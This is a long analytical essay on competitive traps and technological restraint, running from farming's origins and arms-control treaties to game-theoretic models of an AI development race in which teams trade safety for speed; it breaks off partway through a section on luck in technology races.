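| | B refuses | B adopts |
|---|---|---|
| **A refuses** | 0, 0 | −2.87, 2.51 |
| **A adopts** | 2.51, −2.87 | −0.36, −0.36 |

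This is a prisoner's dilemma. If B adopts and A doesn't, A loses 2.87, and it can recover most of that by adopting too. The researchers couldn't prove that adopting alone always benefits a band once the other band has adjusted its defences, but it did in every one of about 373,000 combinations of values in their main search.

It is much harder to establish whether real villages spent a fifth or a third of their time on defence, because guarding a herd leaves few traces. Rowthorn and Seabright point to fortifications, such as the walls of Jericho and a huge ditch around the small village of Banpo in China. Even this evidence is open to dispute, since some archaeologists think the people of Jericho built their first wall to keep out floods and mud.

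### Stores and private fields

Farming may also have been attractive because it prevented hunger. *The Ant and the Grasshopper* (Matranga, 2024) argues that changes in the Earth's orbit made the seasons much harsher towards the end of the ice age. Foragers in the most affected places stored wild food to get through the bad months. They had to stay near their stores, and once they had settled, it was easy to begin planting.

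His model has one band, a hill and a valley. In summer the hill provides 1 + σ units of food, where σ measures how harsh the seasons are. In winter it provides 1 − σ and the valley provides 1 − σ + γ, so γ is what the band gains by moving. A band that settles on the hill gives up γ but can spread its food evenly and eat 1 unit in each season. Matranga assumes that an extra unit matters more to hungry people, in such a way that a band prefers whichever plan has the larger *product* of summer and winter food. With γ at 0.2:

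| | Summer | Winter | Total | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving, mild seasons (σ = 0.4) | 1.4 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 1.12 |
| Moving, harsh seasons (σ = 0.7) | 1.7 | 0.5 | 2.2 | 0.85 |
| Settled, with stores | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The band should keep moving if the seasons are mild and settle if they are harsh. Settling means eating 9% less over the year, but the band will no longer go hungry in winter. Settling is better once σ exceeds (γ + √(4γ + γ²))/2, which is about 0.56 here. Someone who examined the settlers' bones would find that they had eaten less, and might wrongly conclude that settling was a mistake.

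Matranga tested the theory with a simulation of the world's climate over the past 22,000 years. In his preferred estimate, places where the temperature difference between summer and winter was 8°C larger adopted farming about 1,500 years earlier (his introduction gives 1,000). He also checked four predictions in each of the seven regions where people invented farming independently, including whether they settled and stored food before they farmed. The predictions held in 22 of the 28 cases. In Mexico and Central America, though, farming came first. Seven inventions are also very few for a statistical test.

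Bowles and Choi (2016) focus on who owned the harvest. Foragers usually share food widely. In a band of 25 that shared everything, a family that cleared and planted a field would keep one twenty-fifth of the crop. It would share a hunted animal too, but a hunt doesn't take months of work or require saving part of the animal for seed. Farming therefore needed private property, which was impractical while people lived on wild food scattered over a wide area. Bowles and Choi think farming began in the few places where private ownership was already common enough. Although farming wasn't at first a better technology, it let people extend private property to more things, which reduced conflict within the group.

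### Which of these is a trap?

Rowthorn and Seabright describe a trap in the same sense as the fish farms. Each band does best by adopting farming, but both would gain from an enforced agreement not to. In Matranga's model, a band gains by settling whatever its neighbours do, so there is no trap. People have worse options than their ancestors had because the climate is harsher. In Bowles and Choi's account, the obstacle is that one family can't change the rules of ownership alone. A group might get stuck with rules it didn't like, as drivers might get stuck driving on the side of the road they like less, but its members could change the rules together, and it isn't clear that anyone lost.

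In Harari's story, people fall into a trap without competing against rivals. Families could still have faced a prisoner's dilemma, since each gained from the labor of another child while the extra person to feed made land scarcer for all of them. Or they may simply have failed to foresee what would happen centuries later. Nintil takes the second view of farming in general, attributing people's poor health to ignorance about diet rather than to Moloch. That would put farming in the same class as the doctors' useless medicine. Ignorance probably played some part, but Rowthorn and Seabright's model shows that well-informed bands would have made the same choice.

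The accounts predict different patterns in ancient skeletons. If Rowthorn and Seabright are right, farmers on a remote island with no enemies should have stayed about as well fed as foragers, and elsewhere health should have fallen as people built defences. If Matranga is right, people should have become shorter when they settled, even before they farmed, but their bones should show fewer signs of seasonal starvation. Harari's account implies that the first generations of farmers were healthy and that their descendants weren't.

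The Natufians, who lived in the Middle East before farming, became shorter when they settled and began storing food. Matranga adds that early farmers' bones have fewer Harris lines, which can form when a starved child starts growing again. Both findings support Matranga's explanation, though specialists disagree about what Harris lines show, because the lines can also form during normal growth. The Natufian evidence doesn't rule out an arms race, since stored wild seeds need guarding as much as stored wheat. Rowthorn and Seabright acknowledge that archaeologists usually can't date skeletons closely enough to tell whether health fell at once or after the population had grown.

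Matranga seems to have the best evidence about where and when farming began, while the evidence for heavy spending on defence is thin. The two accounts are compatible, though, because families could have settled to avoid hungry winters and then found that their stores attracted raiders.

### Peoples who went back

Quite a few peoples went back after taking up farming, so the change wasn't always one-way. Farmers brought cereals to Britain around 4000 BC, but the archaeologists Chris Stevens and Dorian Fuller argued in 2012 that people there had largely stopped growing them by about 3300 BC. They lived on their herds and on wild foods such as hazelnuts, and cereal growing didn't recover until about 1500 BC. Other archaeologists reply that farmers in parts of Scotland went on growing cereals throughout. Even where crops disappeared, the Britons kept their cattle, so they didn't become foragers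 again.

The Cheyenne of North America lived in villages and grew maize until the eighteenth century, when horses made it much easier to live by hunting bison on the plains.

In *The Dawn of Everything* (2021), the anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow argue that such flexibility was normal. In the Middle East, about 3,000 years passed between the first cultivation of wild cereals and fully domesticated crops. They infer that people grew some food for a long time while taking care not to depend on it. They also describe Amazonian peoples who gardened for part of the year and foraged for the rest. Bowles's evidence fits this quite well, since he notes that domesticating rice in China may have taken as long as 5,000 years.

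The fourth premise is false as a universal claim about farming, but it becomes much more plausible once population has grown. *Spread of the cycles*, an article on feedback in human history, attributes the change to population passing a critical density. When few people share the land, foraging works better than farming. As their numbers rise, game and wild plants become scarce, but farmers can keep clearing new fields, so farming becomes worthwhile. If numbers fall again, people can return to foraging.

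The British case fits this, because Stevens and Fuller found that the population shrank at about the same time as people gave up cereals. They suspect that a worsening climate caused both.

The faster a people grew, the sooner it lost the option of returning to foraging. Suppose a valley can feed ten times as many farmers as foragers, and it starts with as many people as foraging can support. At 1% growth a year, it would be full in about 230 years. At 0.1%, it would take about 2,300 years. Meanwhile, the share of people who would have to leave or starve if everyone went back to foraging would rise from zero to nine in ten. Like the town that outgrew its wells, the valley's people couldn't solve this by an agreement with their neighbours. A slow-growing population might therefore have had many generations to change its mind, but people in any one of them would have had little reason to think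 they would soon lose the chance.

A group that returned to foraging while its neighbors kept farming also risked being attacked by them. The ancestors of the Moriori were Polynesian farmers, but their crops wouldn't grow on the cold Chatham Islands, so they lived by fishing, hunting and gathering. They could do this for centuries because the sea kept everyone else away. In 1835, the Musket Wars led about 900 Māori from a farming society to come to the islands. There were only about 2,000 Moriori, and they had long since outlawed killing.

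### Replacing the foragers

Ancient DNA provides the best evidence on whether foragers had to adopt farming or lose out to those who did. Migrating farmers brought farming to Europe, according to *Ancient genomics*, a 2015 review. One farmer who died in Sweden about 5,000 years ago was more closely related to southern Europeans than to three foragers who lived there at about the same time. So in most of Europe, farming didn't spread simply because foragers chose to copy their neighbours.

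The foragers didn't vanish completely. The study of Iberian genomes suggests that Europeans' genetic height rose again during the Neolithic partly because farmers had children with foragers or their descendants. The review's account of Europe also doesn't apply everywhere. Later DNA studies found that the first farmers in central Anatolia, in modern Turkey, descended mainly from local foragers, so people there seem to have adopted farming themselves.

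Genes can't show how the European foragers lost their land. Farmers may have killed them or driven them away, but they may also have spread disease or had more surviving children. The foragers would have lost in any of these cases, but the pressure on them would have been very different. Farming advanced across Europe at about a kilometre a year, so a band 100 kilometres away had about a century before it arrived. At that pace, selection could explain much of farming's spread.

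### Who was worse off?

Freethought Blogs' *Agriculture was a mistake…except to the 7 billion people* (2016) criticizes Diamond for never defining "mistake". Farming may have been bad for some people and good for others, so whether it was a mistake has to be judged separately for each group.

Whether farming helped its first adopters depends on why they farmed. If Matranga is right, they gave up some food for a life without regular famine, which most people would call a gain. If they were in the trap Rowthorn and Seabright describe, farming left them worse off, and an agreement not to farm would have helped them.

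The foragers who lost their land to farmers have the clearest complaint, because they suffered much of the harm without choosing to farm or sharing in the larger harvests. Their earlier lives weren't necessarily idyllic, though. Foragers kept their numbers down partly by killing infants, and Equitable Growth's *Agriculture the Worst Mistake in the History of the Human Race* doubts that they suffered less murder, rape and kidnapping than farmers. It can't judge whether life got better or worse overall.

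Later generations are the hardest to assess. Of the 460 or so generations since farming began, only the last eight or so have included large numbers of people much richer than any forager. Most of the people who have ever lived were born in between, and many of them were poor, hungry and subject to landlords. But nearly all of them would never have been born without farming. It is hard to say that a choice made someone worse off if he would not have existed without it, a difficulty the philosopher Derek Parfit called the *non-identity problem*.

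Some people avoid the problem by comparing populations instead of individuals. Suppose a region could support a million foragers, each with a well-being of 10, or 10 million farmers, each with a well-being of 7. With farming, average well-being falls, but the total rises from 10 million to 70 million. Someone who cares about the average should regret farming, at least until the farmers' descendants became rich, while someone who cares about the total should welcome it as long as most farmers' lives were worth living. Nintil points out that Alexander, as a utilitarian, need not think a crowded world of poorer people is bad, although he clearly seems to.

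The third premise claims that competition left the competitors themselves worse off, and neither comparison shows this. The claim has to hold for people who were alive when farming began or arrived, because they would have existed either way. The displaced foragers were probably worse off. For the first farmers, the answer depends on whether they feared running out of food in winter more than they feared their neighbours.

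## Technologies that were limited, refused or given up

The Britons who stopped growing cereals around 3300 BC probably did so because the climate worsened and their numbers fell, so they need not have decided that farming was a mistake. Cases in which people deliberately held back from a powerful technology they stood to gain from are better evidence on whether people can refuse one.

### What counts as restraint

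Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, collected such cases in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). He defines restraint as a decision to withhold indefinitely from developing a technology, or at least from using it. (A longer list that Maas put online has about 160 candidates, which he rated for the strength of the restraint and for how well the case transfers to AI.)

Several of Maas's examples are delays that nobody chose. People wove cloth for five thousand years before the flying shuttle appeared in 1733, apparently because nobody had thought of it. English investors neglected powered sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. Maas attributes the decline of electric cars after the 1900s to American buyers who found petrol cars more masculine and better for touring, but the batteries of the time held far less energy than a tank of petrol,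 which is probably enough to explain it. He also lists a 250-year Japanese ban on firearms, but that description overstates what the Tokugawa government did.

Governments have deliberately refused or abandoned some powerful weapons. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, and the United States never built it. Three great powers gave up "death dust", a weapon that would have spread radioactive material. Governments abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that they started or considered.

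The nuclear programmes are the best of these cases because many of the governments had dangerous neighbours. But South Korea and Taiwan stopped under pressure from the United States, which also protected them. South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear bombs and then dismantled them. It did this around 1990, as the Cold War and South Africa's war in Angola were ending. So these states were mostly safe enough to stop, though several had thought otherwise a few years earlier.

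In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, a co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, lists valuable technologies that people have drastically slowed out of concern for safety or ethics, including nuclear power, genetically modified food and human cloning. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, though the bacterium was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries with quite different cultures often adopted similar restrictions without signing any agreement.

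Grace concludes that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people think. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans a year. Nobody was holding penicillin back, so the delay shows that an enormously valuable invention can go undeveloped for a decade even without restraint.

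Some of the restrictions were probably mistakes. *Can a technology really be stopped?* (If Anyone Builds It) argues that American rules on medicine, housing and nuclear power have done great harm but also prove that people can impede a technology.

### Was anybody tempted?

A technology that nobody pursued may not have been worth much. Teller's giant bomb, for example, would have given the United States little that many smaller bombs couldn't provide. If most refused technologies are like that, a long list of them is no evidence that people can turn down an advantage.

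Maas points to a bias in the other direction. People remember new weapons and failed treaties but mostly forget machines that were never built. When a state turns down a promising technology, later observers tend to assume the technology would never have worked. Both biases seem real, and nobody can say which is larger without a full list of what people might have built.

AI Impacts tried to avoid the problem with a stricter definition. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* defines a "resisted technological temptation" as a case where an actor might have expected to capture substantial value from a technology but held back because of harms that wouldn't directly affect that actor. This excludes anyone who avoids a technology for their own safety, and it requires an estimate of the value the actor gave up.

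*Incentivized technologies not pursued*, by AI Impacts, gives values to the nearest power of ten for three cases the group has investigated. Cooling the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere might be worth $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. Countries that rejected nuclear power gave up $1–10 billion and the chance to save 1,000–10,000 lives each year. *Challenge trials*, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, might have saved $1–10 trillion and at least 100,000 lives during the COVID-19 pandemic.

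These sums are large, but in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, Korzekwa (2023) says it isn't clear who could have captured them. Pfizer would have saved many people by finishing its vaccine sooner, but it might not have earned much more. An owner on the lake who turned off his filter kept the gain and passed the harm to others, whereas a company that ran a challenge trial would have taken the blame for any death, and most of the benefit would have gone to the public. If the Moloch argument is right, companies will hold back in that situation, so their restraint doesn't count against it.

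Nuclear power is a better test, since Korzekwa estimates that the United States could save tens of billions of dollars a year by replacing coal with it. He says that American safety rules raised the cost of building a plant tenfold. Regulators had reason to be strict, because they would be blamed for an accident but get little credit for cheap electricity. Plants had been getting cheaper as engineers gained experience, but from about 1970 companies built fewer of them, learnt less and faced rising costs. This is Arthur's process in reverse, in which restraint reinforces itself because a technology falls behind when people stop using it.

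Countries could also manage without nuclear power. Italy rejected it and buys electricity from France, which has plenty. An army that rejected a decisive weapon might find it harder to buy a substitute.

A technology may also be so dangerous to its own user that the user loses nothing by refusing it. Grace illustrates this with a game in which two players each have ten units of wealth and can pay one unit to build a weapon. If only one builds, that player takes the other's ten. She then adds a chance q that building destroys everything both players own. If the other player holds back, building is worth 9 − 20q and holding back is worth 0. If the other player builds, building is worth −1 − 10q and holding back is worth −10.

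| Chance of destruction | Best choice | Kind of game |
|---|---|---|
| Below 45% | Build, whatever the other does | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 45% to 90% | Do whatever the other does | Stag hunt |
| Above 90% | Hold back, whatever the other does | No race |

Grace made up the payoffs, so the percentages have no meaning outside the example. She argues that people who say "arms race" usually assume the first row without checking. In the middle row, the belief that everyone will build can itself cause the race. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) found this belief among both company witnesses and senators at American hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024. It adds that the belief makes legislators' work easier, because they can ignore the problems AI causes instead of working out policies for them.

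### Four attempts at joint restraint

The cases so far mostly involve one country or company acting alone. In the next four, many parties tried to hold back together.

| | Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | Montreal Protocol (1987) | Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Heritable genome editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from defecting | Large for a navy | Small once substitutes were cheap | Doubtful for a nuclear power | Small and slow so far |
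| Number of actors | 5 states | Few producers, all countries as users | Nearly all states | Many clinics and laboratories |
| Ease of detection | Easy | Fairly easy, from air samples | Very hard | Hard before a birth |
| Available substitute | Cruisers, submarines, aircraft | Other coolants and sprays | Nuclear and conventional weapons | Embryo screening |
| Enforcement | Rivals could build again | Trade bans, and money for poor countries | Complaint to the UN Security Council | National law and professional disgrace |
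| Result | Held until 1936 | CFC production almost ended | Soviet Union cheated for about 20 years | Three known children |

The naval treaty comes closest to an escape from a real arms race. After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all planning expensive new battleships. In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed that they build none for ten years and fix their fleets in the ratio 10:10:6, according to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online. The United States would scrap 846,000 tons of old and unfinished ships if Britain scrapped 583,000 tons and Japan 449,000, according to the blog Arms Control Wonk (2012). Japan's chief delegate, Katō Tomosaburō, saw that such a deal would also shrink the American fleet, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*.

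The treaty did not provide for inspectors. According to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Disarmament in Perspective* (1968), the negotiators apparently never considered them and relied on their naval attachés for information. The study concluded that the signatories appear to have kept their word. That slightly overstates their compliance, since Italy built cruisers well over the permitted weight. But a new battleship took years to build and could not be hidden for that long, so a country that cheated would have gained little before its rivals responded.

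The navies kept competing in cruisers, because the treaty limited the size of each cruiser but not the number. Matthew Costlow, an American defence analyst, argues that arms control typically moves competition elsewhere in this way. A further treaty in 1930 limited cruiser fleets as well, so the countries could close the gap once they saw it.

Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the naval treaty, and the limits lapsed two years later. Its leaders wanted an empire more than they wanted to save money, and many of its officers resented the lower ratio. The United States couldn't credibly threaten to outbuild Japan, because its fleet was below the treaty limits and its voters strongly supported disarmament. The Americans had brought Japan into the treaty by offering to limit their own fleet if Japan did the same, but by 1935 they weren't prepared to build more ships if Japan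 refused.

The Montreal Protocol lasted much better. It restricted CFCs, chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. Its members first agreed to halve their use of CFCs and later to end it. They also banned trade in CFCs with countries outside the agreement, gave poorer members more time, and set up a fund to help them switch. Every country in the UN eventually joined. When some factories in eastern China apparently went back to making a banned CFC in the 2010s, scientists detected the emissions by measuring the air, and the emissions fell again.

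Limiting CFCs was an easier problem than it looks because the United States, the biggest user, was not in a prisoner's dilemma. American officials estimated that the country would gain far more from preventing skin cancer than it would spend on substitutes, even if it acted alone. DuPont, the largest producer, stopped opposing limits once it expected to sell the replacements. The Montreal Protocol's trade bans and fund mattered more for countries that would have been happy to keep using cheap CFCs while others paid to protect the ozone layer.

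The Biological Weapons Convention predictably failed to prevent cheating. A laboratory that breeds anthrax for a weapon looks much like one that makes vaccines, and the convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed bad meat. Western governments learnt how big the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Some of the people who ran it later said they had assumed the Americans were cheating too.

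The United States had ended its own biological weapons programme in 1969, and the Soviet programme did not force it to choose between restarting and losing to its rival. President Nixon's advisers thought biological weapons were unreliable and that a nuclear power didn't need them. The Soviet programme shows how easily a state can break a treaty banning such weapons, but the United States survived for twenty years without doing the same. The outcome might have been different if the two had fought a war.

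No treaty covers heritable genome editing, which makes changes to an embryo's DNA that the resulting person can pass on. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited twin girls to resist HIV, and a third edited child was born later. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. Françoise Baylis and colleagues found in 2020 that about 75 countries ban the practice and none expressly permits it.

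Grace thinks this case is notable because countries held back without coordinating, even though edited citizens might make them more competitive. But the temptation is weak at present. Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can screen their embryos instead, and a country that edited embryos for intelligence would wait twenty years for any benefit. Nobody yet knows how to make such edits, since intelligence depends on thousands of genes with tiny effects. If a safe method existed, the bans would be much harder to maintain.

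Four cases are too few to show which conditions matter most. They suggest that detecting cheating matters more when a cheater could gain something before the others found out, and less when there is little to gain. The battleship agreement lasted fourteen years despite strong temptation to cheat.

### The Amish

The Amish, a Christian group of about 400,000 people in North America, refuse many technologies that their non-Amish neighbours use. Each district of a few dozen families sets its own rules. Members discuss them before communion, usually twice a year, and ask whether a device would weaken the community. In Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, many districts keep telephones out of the house but allow a shared one in a shed. A family may accept a lift in a car but not own one, because members with cars might drift away from their neighbours. Someone who breaks the rules after baptism risks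 being shunned.

A community can give up a technology, or accept part of it, while everyone nearby goes on using it. For the Amish, this means more physical work and fewer choices of career. But their numbers double roughly every twenty years, because they have large families and most of their children stay, so in that sense selection currently favours their life without cars.

The Amish could hardly do this without a state to protect them. They won't fight, even in self-defence, so on their own they would be as vulnerable as the Moriori were. American courts and police protect Amish farms from anyone who might want to take them. The government has also exempted the Amish from some rules. In 1972, for example, the Supreme Court let their children leave school after the eighth grade. In Europe, rulers killed many of their ancestors or drove them out.

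The Amish depend on other people's technology. They sell furniture and vegetables to customers who arrive by car, and they go to modern hospitals. If everyone in America became Amish, the country would need someone else to make its medicines and defend its borders. Their example is good evidence that people can refuse some technologies despite economic competition, but it can't show that a state could refuse a weapon, because the Amish rely on an armed state to defend them.

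### Rules that users make and enforce

The American political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied people who share a pasture, fishery or irrigation system. Because each user can gain by taking more than his share, many theorists had expected such groups to ruin their resource unless a government took it over or divided it into private property. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she described groups that had avoided such ruin for centuries. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a 1517 rule let each farmer send only as many cows to the summer pasture as he could feed through the winter. Anyone in the village could check that the rule was followed by counting the cows.

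Ostrom found eight conditions that lasting arrangements for managing a shared resource tended to meet. The arrangements make clear who may use the resource and where its boundaries are, and the rules suit local conditions. The users have a say in changing the rules, and they watch each other or pay monitors who answer to them. Punishments start small and grow with repeated offences. People can settle disputes cheaply, and the government lets them run their own affairs. In large systems, small groups manage their own parts within larger groups.

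Steve therefore might not need to become King of the Lake. The fish farmers could hire a warden, shame first offenders and fine them a little, and keep the heavy fines for repeat offenders. The Amish also meet most of the conditions, including the one about government.

Ostrom's conditions are a better guide to sharing water than to sharing control of the Pacific. The groups she studied had between about 50 and 15,000 members, who lived near each other and expected their children to live there too. No member could win the whole pasture by overgrazing it for one summer. The naval powers were few and could watch each other, but nobody could impose a small fine on Japan, and Japan hoped for a gain that would permanently change its position.

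### Promises, inspections and taxes

Hughes's offer at Washington shows how parties can commit themselves without trusting each other. In the example of the two firms, each earns 3 if both hold back from a technology and 2 if both adopt it. Suppose each can sign a binding contract to hold back that takes effect only if the other signs. A firm loses nothing by signing, because it gets 3 if its rival signs and is otherwise free to adopt and get 2 as before.

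When an agreement has many parties, it matters how many must sign before it takes effect. If the Filter Pact on the lake required all thousand owners to sign, Mike could no longer earn $999 by staying out. His refusal would block the pact, and he would earn nothing instead of $700. But any other stubborn owner could block it too. If 900 signatures were enough, members would earn $600 each and outsiders $900, so every owner would hope to be one of the hundred outside. The Montreal Protocol required ratification by at least eleven countries that together accounted for two thirds of the world's consumption, and its bans on trade with non-members made staying out less attractive.

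A contract like this works only if each side can check whether the other is keeping it. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* raises this objection to a conditional pause in AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) replies, in effect, that inspectors could track advanced chips because few factories make them.

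The 1968 study found no meaningful relationship between supervision and compliance in the interwar treaties. Germany repeatedly broke the Treaty of Versailles despite elaborate inspections, while the naval powers mostly kept treaties that had none. The study's explanation is that countries kept agreements they had negotiated and broke those that others had imposed. That seems right, but it doesn't make inspection useless. The victors sent inspectors to Germany because they expected it to cheat, and the inspectors found most of the violations but had no power to stop them.

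Detection and punishment can partly replace each other. In the two-firm game, a fine of more than 1 prevents adoption if the authorities catch every offender. If they catch only one in four, the fine has to be more than 4.

A tax can achieve the same result more flexibly. If each polluting farm had to pay for the $999 of harm it did to the others, nearly every owner would buy a $300 filter. An owner whose awkward pond needed a $2,000 filter would keep polluting and pay the tax, which is the better outcome because the filter would cost more than the damage. A tax suits harms that build up gradually, but if a single user could do irreparable damage, a government would do better to ban the technology or control how fast it develops.

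*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models the second option. People can learn about a dangerous technology by developing it, which may be irreversible, and also by waiting, which means going without its benefits in the meantime. Going slowly lets them stop if they get bad news. The paper shows that a regulator can set a speed limit that adapts to what people learn, without knowing exactly how the firm developing the technology learns or what it wants. This is a more precise version of Collingridge's advice to keep technologies flexible. But the model assumes that the firm must obey the regulator, and no regulator has that power over states.

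### A single controlling power

Alexander's answer is to create a *Gardener*, a power over the whole world that would stop competition from destroying what people value and leave them free to flourish under its protection. He doubts that any human government could do this and hopes for a superintelligence that shares human values. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses a more neutral word, *singleton*, for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy. A singleton could be a world democracy, a dictatorship or a machine.

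A single world government would end the trap because it would have no rivals whose weapons it had to match. The Tokugawa government ended the trap this way on a smaller scale, within Japan.

The obvious objection is that a singleton replaces a trap with unchecked power. Competition also does some good, because an employer who treats his workers badly may lose them to another, and a government that ruins its country may lose its people to a neighbouring one. A world ruler would have no rival to lose people to. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in 2008 that a totalitarian world government could last far longer than past tyrannies, partly because its subjects would have no freer country to envy or escape to. Those who set up a Gardener would also have to get its values right on the first attempt, because by definition nobody could remove it.

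Alexander would reply that unlimited competition leads to disaster anyway, so it is worth staking everything on one ruler. That reply is strong if he is right about competition. But if treaties, taxes and ordinary slack can hold back the worst traps for decades at a time, people have much less reason to take that gamble.

An international authority with power over a single technology might be enough to limit it. Under the Baruch Plan of 1946, the United States proposed that such an authority control atomic energy everywhere, while national governments kept their other powers. The Soviet Union refused, partly because the Americans would have kept their bombs until the controls were working. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review, reports more generally that rivals are unlikely to see a proposal as fair if it locks in one nation's lead.

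Such an authority is also hard to keep narrow. The King of the Lake needs only enough force to collect a few hundred dollars from a fish farmer. An authority that could forcibly stop a great power from building a weapon would have to be stronger than that great power, and its members would then need a way to stop it from using that strength for anything else.

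## The race to build advanced AI

No international authority limits the development of artificial intelligence, so the companies and governments building it decide for themselves how fast to go. People who call this a race usually assume it is a prisoner's dilemma. Others think it is closer to a stag hunt, in which the developers would stop if they trusted each other.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks from AI. Competition between developers or states ranked among the five most severe. The experts' average estimate was a 16.6% chance that it would cause a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments carried on as they were. Either more than a million deaths or losses of over $100 billion counted as a catastrophe. The experts thought practical precautions would reduce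 the chance to 10% or less, but they did not expect precautions to bring it that low for AI weapons or the concentration of power.

### Skimping on safety to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

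A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it minds losing as much as it minds a disaster.

A team can add at most 1 to its score by dropping every precaution, so µ measures how much skill matters compared with recklessness. If µ is 10, a careless team will rarely beat a more capable one. If µ is close to 0, the outcome depends almost entirely on recklessness, and in equilibrium the teams take almost no precautions.

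Suppose that no team knows how capable it is, or how capable the others are. This is less odd than it sounds, because a company can know its budget and staff without knowing how hard advanced AI is to build. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning rather than losing is worth *se* to it, so it gains ε*se*/µ. But it would have won one race in *n* anyway, and its AI is now more dangerous in those races too, which costs it ε/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

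*s* = µ/(*en*)

If this comes to more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.

If two teams have *e* = 1 and µ = 2, the formula gives *s* = 1, so both take every precaution despite their strong enmity. Each has a 50% chance of building an AI that works. If one team lowered its safety to 0.9, it would win about 55% of the time, but a tenth of those wins would end in disaster, so its chance of building an AI that works would fall to about 49%.

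With five such teams, *s* falls to 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. A small cut in safety still adds as much to a team's chance of winning as before, but the team now wins only one race in five, so it has less to lose by making its own AI dangerous.

The two-team race becomes a trap if the technology makes skill matter less, even if the teams' feelings about each other stay the same. With µ = 1, both teams choose a safety of 0.5, and each has only a 25% chance of building an AI that works. If they agreed on complete safety, each would have a 50% chance. But if one team kept to that agreement, the other could raise its chance to about 54% by lowering its safety to about 0.82.

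### What the teams know about each other

If each team knows its own capability *x* but not its rivals', it chooses

*s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1)

again with a maximum of 1. Strong teams can afford to be careful, while weak ones gamble because they would probably lose otherwise.

If everyone knows everyone's capability, only the leader's margin Δ over the second team matters. Suppose the leader chooses safety *s*. To overtake it, the second team must lower its own safety to just under *s* − Δ, which is then also its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking isn't worth it when *s* − Δ is no more than (1 − *e*)*s*, or in other words when *s* is no more than Δ/*e*. The leader therefore chooses

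*s* = Δ/*e*

which is the most care it can take without tempting the second team to overtake it. A lead of 0.3 over a rival with *e* = 1 allows a safety of only 0.3, and the race ends in disaster 70% of the time. If *e* is 0.5, the same lead allows a safety of 0.6.

Averaging over all the capabilities that the teams might have gives the overall chance of disaster:

- If nobody knows any capability, it is 1 − µ/(*en*), or 0 once µ reaches *en*.
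- If each team knows only its own, it is 1 − *n*µ/[(*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)] while µ is below *en* − *e* + 1, and (*en* − *e* + 1)ⁿ/[(*n* + 1)µⁿ] above that.
- If everyone knows everything, it is 1 − µ/[*e*(*n* + 1)] while µ is below *e*. Above that, one adds (µ − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/[*e*(*n* + 1)µⁿ].

With µ = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
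|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

As expected, more teams and more enmity make disaster more likely. Surprisingly, the teams in every row are safest when they know least. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, as does a leader who knows that another team is close behind, but an ignorant team has no particular reason to do so.

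There are exceptions. If *e* is only 0.2 and µ is 0.5, two teams that know each other's capabilities face a 35% chance of disaster, compared with 72% if each knows only its own. Adding teams can also reduce the risk when each knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, because a weak team seldom wins against many rivals. With *e* = 0.5 and µ = 5, the chance of disaster is 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five.

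Armstrong and colleagues conclude that merging teams and building trust between them would usually help. They are more cautious about secrecy, since it can make trust harder to build.

### Luck and laggards

In this model the highest score always wins, but real research involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, therefore let the weaker of two states win sometimes. If the states' scores are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first wins with probability

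exp(*mk*₁)/[exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)]

The number *m* measures how decisive a lead is. If one state's score is 0.2 higher, it wins 55% of the time when *m* is 1 and 98% when *m* is 20.

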